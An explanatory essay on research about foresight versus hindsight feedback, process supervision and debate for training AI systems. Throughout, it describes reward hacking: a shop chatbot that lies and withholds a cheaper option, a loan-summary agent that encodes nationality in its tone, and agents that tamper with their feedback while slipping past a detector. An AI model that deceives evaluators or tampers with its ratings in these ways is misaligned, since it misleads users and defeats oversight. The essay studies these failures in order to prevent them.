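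Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer needs an 8K television. A suitable television is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. According to the world model, the only television in stock has a 10 per cent chance of being suitable. If the chatbot says it probably isn't suitable, the customer buys nothing. If the chatbot says it is, the customer buys it and is 95 per cent sure that it is suitable. The false claim has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a hindsight value of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The honest answer has a value of 0 in both cases, so training on foresight favours the lie, while training on hindsight favours the honest answer.

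### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested this with three simulated advice services: a shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In each, the user had a requirement and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot was given a table of each option's price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

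The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, making the choices and then choosing which of two conversations it preferred. For each service, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. With immediate feedback, the simulated user compared the conversations without any further information. With partial hindsight, the researchers first told it whether its choice met the requirement.

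The researchers measured true utility separately. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an unsuitable option scored −1. A suitable option scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 both have 8K resolution, a customer who needs 8K and buys the more expensive one scores 0.77.

As Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback in the shop, average satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. No purchase can have a utility below −1, so at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With partial hindsight, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but average utility was higher, at 0.18. The restaurant and course services showed the same pattern.

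The researchers then had 200 people use shopping chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before | Rating after | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

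People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they saw the results. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal bad advice, although the participants chose from a short menu of questions and read answers generated in advance. The training comparisons came from a language model, but they seem realistic. In all ten scenarios checked, the model preferred the same shop as most of the 30 people asked.

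Training with partial hindsight also led one chatbot to withhold information. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have learned afterwards that it did have adjustable racks. The purchase scored 0.81 on the researchers' measure, but the feedback didn't show that the customer could have saved $180.

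Hindsight also has to last long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the difference in utility between two policies can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps of hindsight. With γ at 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. A higher γ gives the distant future more weight, so the evaluator has to wait longer or someone has to simulate further ahead.

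### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an evaluator could arrive at approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The further down the list, the more approval depends on what actually happens. The coding agent that can disable an alarm shows what changes:

1. The evaluator imagines finishing the task personally and approves of actions that would help. An evaluator who intends to do sound work has no use for a silent alarm, so disabling it scores low. This is very safe but restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for a plan the evaluator couldn't carry out.
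2. The evaluator assumes that the agent will finish the task and predicts how useful the action will be, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows more plans, since it is easier to judge a plan than to invent and execute one. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models.
3. The evaluator asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers. The agent can now use plans that only the predictor understands, but the evaluator has to trust the predictor's advice.
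4. The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the resulting score determines the approval. Suppose the evaluator makes a mistake that the alarm would have caught. With the alarm off, the recorded score is higher, so disabling it appears to have helped.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. It can disable the alarm and do faulty work there, and the first step earns approval for the result. The only protection is whatever the simulator leaves out. If it doesn't model the alarm, the agent gains nothing by disabling the real one.
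6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the evaluator calculates approval from the final reward. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The method in *RLHS* is closest to the fourth construction, because the user makes the purchase and a model simulates the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this construction gives an agent an incentive to nudge the evaluator towards actions that complete a hack. The dishwasher chatbot did something similar on a small scale when it steered the customer to a purchase that would pass the only check.

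Nobody has yet measured how much safety each construction gives up. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* proposes testing the fourth and fifth in the grid with the camera, but its pilot experiments don't include them.

### When another model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth construction with their loan applications, where the agent's summaries should leave out nationality. This time, a model kept frozen during training made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

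The agent still had a one-step horizon and couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too.

Two summaries by an agent under ordinary training show how tone can carry this information. Both describe a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113, and neither mentions nationality. The agent wrote that a Welsh applicant, marked for acceptance in the biased data, had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". It wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant, marked for rejection, had very little disposable income left after expenses, and that this needed careful consideration.

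The frozen model only had to respond to a gloomy summary as most readers would, without any information about the code. This hack is therefore fairly easy, and a frozen partner would block hacks that require both steps to adapt to each other. But the hack still shows that a short horizon gives little protection if later results affect the approval.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The third construction can fail in the same way even if nobody observes an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an evaluator who uses a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the decision will score well. The evaluator sees a high price and approves the summary without knowing why it is good.

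An accurate market would price a perfectly coded summary at 1 point and a neutral one at about 0.4, so training would favour the code. Less perceptive traders might miss the code, and then their prices would do no harm. Training can favour the code even when the traders are honest, because they are predicting what score the records will show, while the evaluator wanted to know whether the decision would be fair.

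Traders could instead bet on whether the evaluator would call the decision fair after an investigation. But an investigator who missed the code would settle those bets wrongly, and traders who expected this would still give the coded summary a high price. A research team might be more useful because it could explain its prediction and the evaluator could reject the explanation, though the evaluator would still depend on the team to mention what matters.

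### Rating an action the agent may not have taken

An agent might also interfere with the rating itself, for example by changing the file that stores it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to remove the benefit of doing so. At each step, the agent independently chooses two actions using the same probabilities, one to take and one to ask the evaluator about. The evaluator rates the action it was asked about, and training adjusts only how likely the agent is to choose that action.

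Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the evaluator rates the action the agent takes, working gets 1 and pressing gets 10, so the agent learns to press.

Now suppose the agent takes one action and asks about another, choosing each option half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50 per cent chance that it has just pressed the button, so the bonus averages 5. The agent therefore averages 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing. The gap is still 1, as it would be without tampering, so the agent learns to work.

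Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average direction in which training adjusts the agent, under an assumption they call additive, query-independent corruption. The assumption is that if the true rating is d, the agent receives d + c, where c may depend on the state the agent has reached but not on the action it asked about.

Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions, which they call "self-aggrandizing", might raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent might send the evaluator a message praising messages of that kind. In the example above, if pressing the button added 10 only to ratings of pressing, questions about pressing would earn 5 on average and questions about working only 1. But if the agent pressed just 5 per cent of the time, questions about pressing would earn 0.5 on average, less than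 questions about working. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work despite some violations of the assumption, if the harmful actions are rare enough.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. With two independent runs for most methods, they found:

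| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step, on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step, on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, on feedback the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The short horizon accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but moved them when they happened to pass by. Decoupling removed the incentive to do that too. The tampering detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but agents trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and they tampered without setting it off in 46 per cent of episodes.

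Decoupled approval protects the rating on its way to the agent, but the rating still has to be good. In these experiments, the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. A person would often have to rate an action the agent hadn't taken, with no result to look at. Decoupling therefore relies on the evaluator's foresight even more than ordinary approval does.

### Do the two lessons conflict?

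Farquhar and colleagues reply directly to Liang and colleagues. They classify the chatbot's flattery as a single-step hack and say that hindsight feedback can bring multi-step hacks back. For future superhuman models, they think it would be safer to use foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving evaluators better tools.

The two experiments are compatible because they differ in what the outcome measured and whether the agent could exploit it. In the shop, the simulated user learned whether the television met the requirement, and the chatbot couldn't change the television. In the loan test, the recorded "correct" decision was biased, and the agent could influence the decision through its summary. If the labels had been fair, the frozen model's score would have given the agent no reason to convey nationality.

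Hindsight feedback could fail in the shop, too. Suppose the chatbot also writes to customers a week later, before they give their final rating, and tells them that the picture will sharpen after a software update. A false claim at the sale followed by this reassurance could earn a high rating. With foresight feedback on each message, the chatbot wouldn't gain at the sale from what it could say a week later, but it could still gain by lying at the sale. Hindsight feedback keeps an agent from gaining by misleading the evaluator within one step, as long as the outcome exposes the lie, and foresight feedback keeps it from gaining by arranging later results.

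The hindsight in *RLHS* is also partly a forecast, because a model simulates the outcomes. The main benefit comes from making that forecast independent of what the chatbot said. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker model, the forecasts were inaccurate, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. With immediate feedback, which reflects the customer's impression, utility was −0.71.

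That independence is easy to achieve in a shop because a conversation doesn't change a television's resolution. The world model can ignore what the chatbot said and still predict whether the television is suitable. But a coding agent changes the program, and perhaps the alarm. A simulator would have to include those changes to predict their effects, and including them would give the agent something to exploit. The results therefore apply better to advice than to agents that act on the world.

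The customers in the shop lacked facts that already existed. An evaluator with the product table could have caught the false claims before anyone bought anything, which supports Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion of better-informed foresight. Such foresight would help less with questions that present facts don't settle, such as whether a student will still find a course useful in a year.

The evidence favours showing evaluators the results of advice before they judge it, if people can check those results independently. But the loan test is a strong reason to have evaluators give approval without seeing outcomes when the task is long and the agent can affect the records.

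### Correcting the evaluator with past outcomes

An evaluator who never learns the results will keep making the same mistakes. A middle course is to use past outcomes to improve the evaluator's later forecasts, but not to change the score of any action that caused those outcomes. The evaluator who overlooked the drawbacks of a quick patch would learn about them a month later and rate the next one lower.

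For this to work, the evaluator has to make the forecast before seeing the result. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains predictors on events whose outcomes are already known, but hides all later information from them. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that training on results alone ignores what an agent expected when it acted. Its method records whether the agent expected success, expected failure, or was uncertain. A similar record for evaluators would distinguish a confident mistake from a known risk.

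*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses hindsight to teach the agent what it could have anticipated, whereas earlier methods use it to change how the agent acts. However, the same model makes the predictions and chooses the actions, so the evaluator and agent aren't fully separate.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues first trained a judge to predict which of two scientific papers from the same field and period had more citations. They used 720,341 pairs, and the judge received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raised the accuracy of the larger of their main models from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent on papers published after the training period.

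The judge was then used to train a second model to propose research ideas. For each starting paper, the second model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Past outcomes had shaped the judge, but it scored the new ideas before anyone had a chance to cite them.

Such correction may be badly needed. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested whether eight general-purpose reward models could pick which of two research ideas had the greater impact. They were right between 43.7 and 50.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trained an idea generator on a learned measure of impact, and other language models rated the generator's ideas above those from the comparison methods. But both this paper and the work of Tong and colleagues rely on models' judgments, not later citations,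 as evidence that the new ideas are better.

### Does this reopen the same channel more slowly?

It can, if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Take the evaluator in the coding example who missed the cost of the quick patch. Suppose that after each round of training, this evaluator moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards the recorded later reward, which for disabling the alarm is a false +10. With the immediate rewards added, the approvals are:

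| Rounds of correction | A: patch quickly | B: repair carefully | C: disable alarm | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | A |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | B |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | B |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | C |

Correcting the evaluator first fixes its mistake and then trains it to reward the hack. Slower correction would only delay this change. A developer who didn't know the alarm records were false wouldn't know to stop after the fourth round.

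The table assumes that the records contain examples of all three actions. Here the middle course has a real advantage over outcome training, because an agent whose evaluator sees no use in disabling the alarm will seldom do it, so the evaluator will seldom see the false +10. The agent also gains nothing now by creating a misleading record for a later evaluator to learn from. But the agent may disable the alarm by chance, or the evaluator may generalise from similar cases, such as a deleted error log. Repeated correction can then act like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, making behaviour with good recorded results more common even though no agent aims at those results.

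Developers can reduce this risk by choosing outcomes the agent couldn't have influenced. Tong and colleagues used citation records from papers published before their idea generator existed. If they retrained the judge on citations of the generator's own ideas, the judge could start giving higher ratings to anything in those ideas that attracted citations without improving the science. Old records are imperfect too, because some papers written by people also attract more citations than they deserve.

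Another safeguard is to audit outcomes before the evaluator learns from them. If an audit found that the true later value of disabling the alarm was −8, correcting the evaluator would lower its rating of that action while still fixing its mistake about the patch. The learned evaluator in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* relied on such information, because one of its two models was trained on examples showing which behaviour was a hack. Developers who can't recognise a hack afterwards won't have such examples.

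How the evaluator learns also matters. A person who reads why last month's patch failed can understand the cause and look for it in the next patch, but a network fitted to the records may learn only that high scores follow when alarms stay silent. Like the price in the prediction market, its approval would then predict the score accurately but not help in deciding whether the action was good.

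## When a reasoning step is graded, is the grade a forecast?

In process supervision, an evaluator grades the steps of a piece of work, and the grade can be of two kinds. One kind records whether a step is correct. This requires no prediction, since a line of algebra, for example, is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it. The other kind is a forecast, because it records whether the step makes success more likely.

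Suppose a model has to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If it writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and then 5x = 6x − 14, an evaluator can check each line against the one before. If it instead says it will try whole numbers one at a time, it has said nothing false, but whether the step is a good one depends on how soon the search will reach 14.

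Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use different names for models that give these two grades. A process reward model judges whether the current step is correct. A value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, much like the Q-values in the golf example.

Instructions to human graders often mix judging whether a step is correct with forecasting where it will lead. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, which could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right answer. Graders need some foresight to recognise the second kind.

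Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, told graders to mark a step as positive only if it was correct and also made progress. Correct steps that made no progress were marked neutral. The graders could see the right final answer, so their grades contained some hindsight too. The progress requirement made little difference when the researchers used a model trained on these grades to choose solutions. The model chose correctly 78.2 per cent of the time if neutral steps counted as good and 77.4 per cent if they counted as bad.

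### Ought's case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out Ought's argument in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022). They point out that people already trust some work without seeing the results of similar work. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

To train AI systems this way, developers would divide a long task into short steps that make sense by themselves. A system asked whether iron supplements are worth taking could clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unreliable ones and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate or judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements helped.

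Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that outcome training will improve the wrong abilities first, because some outcomes come too late to train on. Developers can easily collect data on what keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation, but not on what a policy does over decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect more capable systems to game outcome measures if that is easier than producing good results.

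For decisions like a product launch, process supervision is largely foresight feedback. A supervisor who judges a launch proposed by Ought's business adviser, mentioned earlier, can check the adviser's arithmetic and market research in advance, but still has to predict whether customers will buy the product.

Ought also worries that developers will adopt outcome training by default, because they can almost always improve a system on a given measure by adjusting all its parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, and people can no longer supervise them one by one. In both computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced earlier, more structured ones.

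Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that a process-based system could resist this pressure. If one component proposed a change only because it raised the overall score, another could reject it for making the system harder to understand. A reader of Ought's Alignment Forum post asked why developers would include such a rule when under strong pressure to improve the final result. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to succeed by being cheaper, for example if many robot makers could share one vision network. Ought would be satisfied if most systems, though not all, were largely process-based by the time AI transforms the world.

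### The first comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on primary-school word problems. Their most outcome-based model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while their most process-based model imitated solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models to help choose among 96 solutions to each problem. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and a process reward model learned from human grades of individual steps.

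| Training and method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The approaches produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained on final answers more often reached right ones through bad reasoning. In one solution, the model correctly calculated that someone used 12 face masks in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are noisy, however. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if both graders had to find an error, and 31.7 per cent if only one did.

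The outcome reward model unexpectedly learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step grades 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this effect. It rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a solution succeeds, and the model also gets better at checking steps.

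This works when bad steps lead to bad outcomes. Uesato and colleagues note that this link is unusually strong in mathematics, but that in other settings a bad step, such as manipulating users, might raise their reported satisfaction. They recommend outcome feedback where outcomes can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

One of their methods already had a horizon of one step. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the process reward model picked one. Training on the chosen steps gave 12.9 per cent wrong answers and 3.8 per cent flawed reasoning, about the same as the best outcome-based method that also started from imitation.

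Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and far more human feedback, with about 800,000 grades for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model, built from GPT-4, chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of them. On recent science exams and mathematics competitions, it chose a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

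The large reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the supervision differed. Process supervision again did better. They attribute this to easier credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from being told that an attempt failed, while a step grade shows where it went wrong.

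Lightman and colleagues described their result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But the reward models only selected among finished solutions, and no model was trained on their scores, so the experiments couldn't show whether a model would learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

The process reward model accepted one such mistake in a problem where Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The solution overlooked that Bob now had two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so it gave the chance of restoring the original bags as 1/6 instead of 1/3.

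### Grading a step by finishing the solution many times

Human step grades are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, a language model finishes the solution N times from that step, and the software counts how many of these attempts succeed:

- Soft label = successful completions / N
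- Hard label = 1 if at least one completion succeeds, and 0 otherwise

Wang and colleagues used eight completions. If two succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the same approach in two later systems, MiPS and OmegaPRM.

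Training on these grades raised one small model's accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on school problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on competition problems. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8 and 31.3 per cent, respectively.

The soft label estimates the Q-value of a step for the model that finishes the solution. It comes entirely from recorded outcomes, so nobody has to judge whether the step is correct or foresee where it will lead. The reward model's later grade is a forecast of those outcomes.

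In mathematics this is fairly safe, because a model can't change the right answer. But suppose a developer used the method for the coding agent that can disable an alarm. Many completions that continue from disabling the alarm would end in recorded success, so that step would get a high label. The reward model would grade the step before the agent finished the task, but the grade would still depend on outcomes in the way the MONA paper warns against.

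Even in mathematics, these labels are an unreliable guide to correctness. A model may recover from an error, or fail after a perfectly good step. Zhang and colleagues compared process reward models trained on three kinds of label:

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (score out of 100) | Choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
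| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People's judgments | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The score for finding errors combines how often a reward model located the first mistake in a flawed solution with how often it accepted a correct one. Human labels produced the highest score, even though there were fewer of them. Sampled completions were the best labels for choosing solutions with the right final answer, which is closer to what they measure. But their advantage was small, and a simple majority vote did slightly better, at 66.2 per cent.

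Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and the language model's judgments agreed on where the error was. This left about 40 per cent of the data. A reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgments.

### Progress for which solver?

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should measure progress rather than correctness, because a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer. They measure progress as the change in the chance of success from before a step to after it.

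For example, one step might lower the chance of success from 60 to 55 per cent, while another raises it from 20 to 40 per cent. A search that keeps the partial solution with the better chance will keep the one with the first step, and so reward a harmful step. Scoring steps by progress ranks the second higher, at +20 points against −5.

A step's chance of leading to success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues show that when the model in training finishes it, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards gives the same training update as outcome rewards alone. The step grades add no foresight in this case, because ordinary outcome training already credits each action with its advantage, which is the same quantity as the progress reward.

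They therefore calculate progress for a different model, called the prover. A very strong prover can succeed after almost any step, and a very weak one almost never can, so neither is much use for identifying which steps helped. A prover between these extremes is more useful, and it can be weaker than the model it helps to train. With such a prover, training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

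### When do step rewards preserve the best outcome?

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition. At every point in a task, any action with the highest value under the step rewards must also have the highest expected final outcome. With h for everything that has happened so far, the condition is

Best actions by step rewards at h ⊆ best actions by final outcome at h

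The sign ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second. Any action with the highest reward, even if tied, must therefore be one of the best actions, but the rewards don't have to equal the outcomes.

An example with invented numbers shows how step rewards can break this rule. An agent has two steps to investigate a fault before naming its cause, and starts with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Reading the log raises the chance to 70 per cent, but no second step can raise it further. Starting a memory recorder leaves the chance at 50 per cent, but running the program again afterwards raises it to 95 per cent.

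| First step | Chance after this step | Chance after the best second step | Grade for correctness | Grade for immediate progress | Grade from an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 70% | 70% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Start the recorder | 50% | 95% | 1 | 0 | 45 |

With a one-step horizon, grades for immediate progress violate the condition because they lead the agent to read the log. Grades for correctness also violate it, because both steps are valid and get the same grade, so the agent may choose the worse one. Grades that are accurate forecasts satisfy the condition. An evaluator who grades only correctness avoids making predictions, but can't tell the agent which correct step to take.

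A longer horizon can also solve the problem. If training adds γ times the progress made at the second step, the recorder's score is 45γ and the log's is still 20, so the recorder scores higher when γ is above about 0.44.

Wu and colleagues observed a similar change in a simulated task where agents incurred a penalty for using tools that gave clues about a hidden target. The researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like the ideal planner, while those trained on one-step rewards behaved most like a rule that considers only a clue's immediate value. As γ rose, the agents' choices switched towards the planner's between 0.5 and 0.7, and violations of the condition disappeared from the test cases between 0.9 and 0.95. A small language model given written descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast between outcome training and one-step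 training.

The forecasts don't have to be perfect. If the best action beats every other action by at least m, the condition still holds when the forecast of each action's value is off by less than m/2. In the example, the recorder's advantage is 25 points, so forecasts that are off by less than 12.5 points still favour it.

Developers can also use potential-based shaping, which gives each situation a score, then adds to the agent's reward when the score rises and subtracts from it when the score falls. Over a whole task, these adjustments cancel out except for an amount fixed at the start, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. But they cancel only if training counts all the later adjustments. With a one-step horizon, the agent may choose a step only because it raises the score immediately.

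The condition also assumes that the final outcome is a good measure of what people want. In the earlier coding example, disabling the alarm gives the highest recorded outcome, so step rewards that satisfied the condition would still favor that hack. An evaluator should disapprove of disabling the alarm, even though that disapproval violates the condition.

### Why final answers won in mathematics and code

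Step grades had worked well in mathematics, but the Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for it instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rules that check whether a final answer is right and tests that check whether a program works. DeepSeek preferred such rules wherever possible because they are hard to manipulate.

It used the same kind of reward in 2025 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project and gave several reasons for dropping them:

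- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to grade steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the grader then needs retraining.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a related problem with a reward model for helpfulness. The model being trained can learn to write answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't prefer, and its performance on complex reasoning can fall as a result. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step grades can likewise exploit systematic flaws in the grader, a risk that Lightman and colleagues' experiments didn't test.

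DeepSeek's choice fits the advice of Uesato and colleagues, because a mathematical answer is quick and reliable to check. The fit is weaker for code, since a program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs. Outcome training did win in these fields, as Ought feared, but their outcomes arrive within seconds. Ought was more concerned about tasks whose outcomes take years.

### Why step grades returned for agents

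On long tasks, an agent may learn almost nothing from a single verdict at the end. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that researchers were responding to this problem with more detailed rewards for individual steps.

In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in a small language model early in training, which failed in 96.5 per cent of its attempts at long tasks. A common training method compares the final results of a group of attempts at the same task, but in 85.6 per cent of groups every attempt failed, so there was no difference in final results to learn from. Yet 72.2 per cent of the actions in failed attempts provided useful information, for example by completing part of the task.

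To use this information, the researchers had a language model write a checklist for each type of task before training. Each checklist listed evidence to find, intermediate results to achieve and invalid actions to avoid. Training then rewarded or penalised each action according to the checklist, and also took the final outcome into account.

One part of the reward counts each useful item only the first time the agent achieves it, so the agent can't increase that part by repeating itself, unlike the agents that walked in circles for praise. On a simulated shopping site, the method scored between 6.0 and 12.6 per cent higher than competing methods.

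Here, the foresight comes from whoever writes the checklist, who has to predict which intermediate results will matter. An agent that finds a good but unexpected route may receive little credit until the task succeeds.

Some checks on an agent's steps need no forecast. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses software to check that each operation has the form its definition requires. But a well-formed command to disable an alarm would pass this check even if disabling it were a bad idea. According to the paper, it is often unclear whether an agent's action is correct, so other methods estimate the action's quality from eventual outcomes.

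Step grades are also used for long reports. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, trained models to write one paragraph at a time. An evaluator model scored each paragraph on how well it fitted its heading, followed from the earlier text and addressed the question, and the score affected only that paragraph.

This method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of research reports from 35.85 to 38.84 and worked better than giving each report a single score. It also beat a version that added up the same paragraph scores over the whole report, which suggests that the short horizon itself helped. None of the three criteria measures whether a paragraph prepares the reader for something later, so the method may undervalue paragraphs that do.

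The same model graded the reports in training and in the main test, but a second evaluator ranked the methods in the same order, which makes the result more convincing. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that if training and testing are based on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can appear to improve without getting better at the task.

A grader can judge only the steps it can see. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not match its internal reasoning. Newer models also solve more hard problems with little visible reasoning. An agent's commands and edits remain visible, but the evaluator usually has to predict their effects to judge whether they are wise.

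## Can debate give a judge foresight that the judge lacks?

An evaluator who reads every one of an agent's commands may still not know what they will lead to. In debate, a second model has a reason to tell the evaluator, or judge, whatever the first one left out. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, two models competing for a judge's verdict should do best by telling the truth, even about matters the judge couldn't have worked out alone.

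### One line through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At several points, the judge might have felt sure of a wrong answer. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

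The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, the replies to each point, the replies to those replies, and so on, but the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on a vast number of possible games. A novice can't evaluate the opening, but can count the score at the end of one game between two strong players. If both played as well as possible, the result shows which side had the better position at the start.

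Each extra statement lets the judge settle harder questions. Write H for the judge's verdict, which is yes or no, on a question q. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob makes a reply y, Alice can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes

This means there is some statement for which the judge says yes whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating terms. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in a class called PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an astronomically long time. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error.

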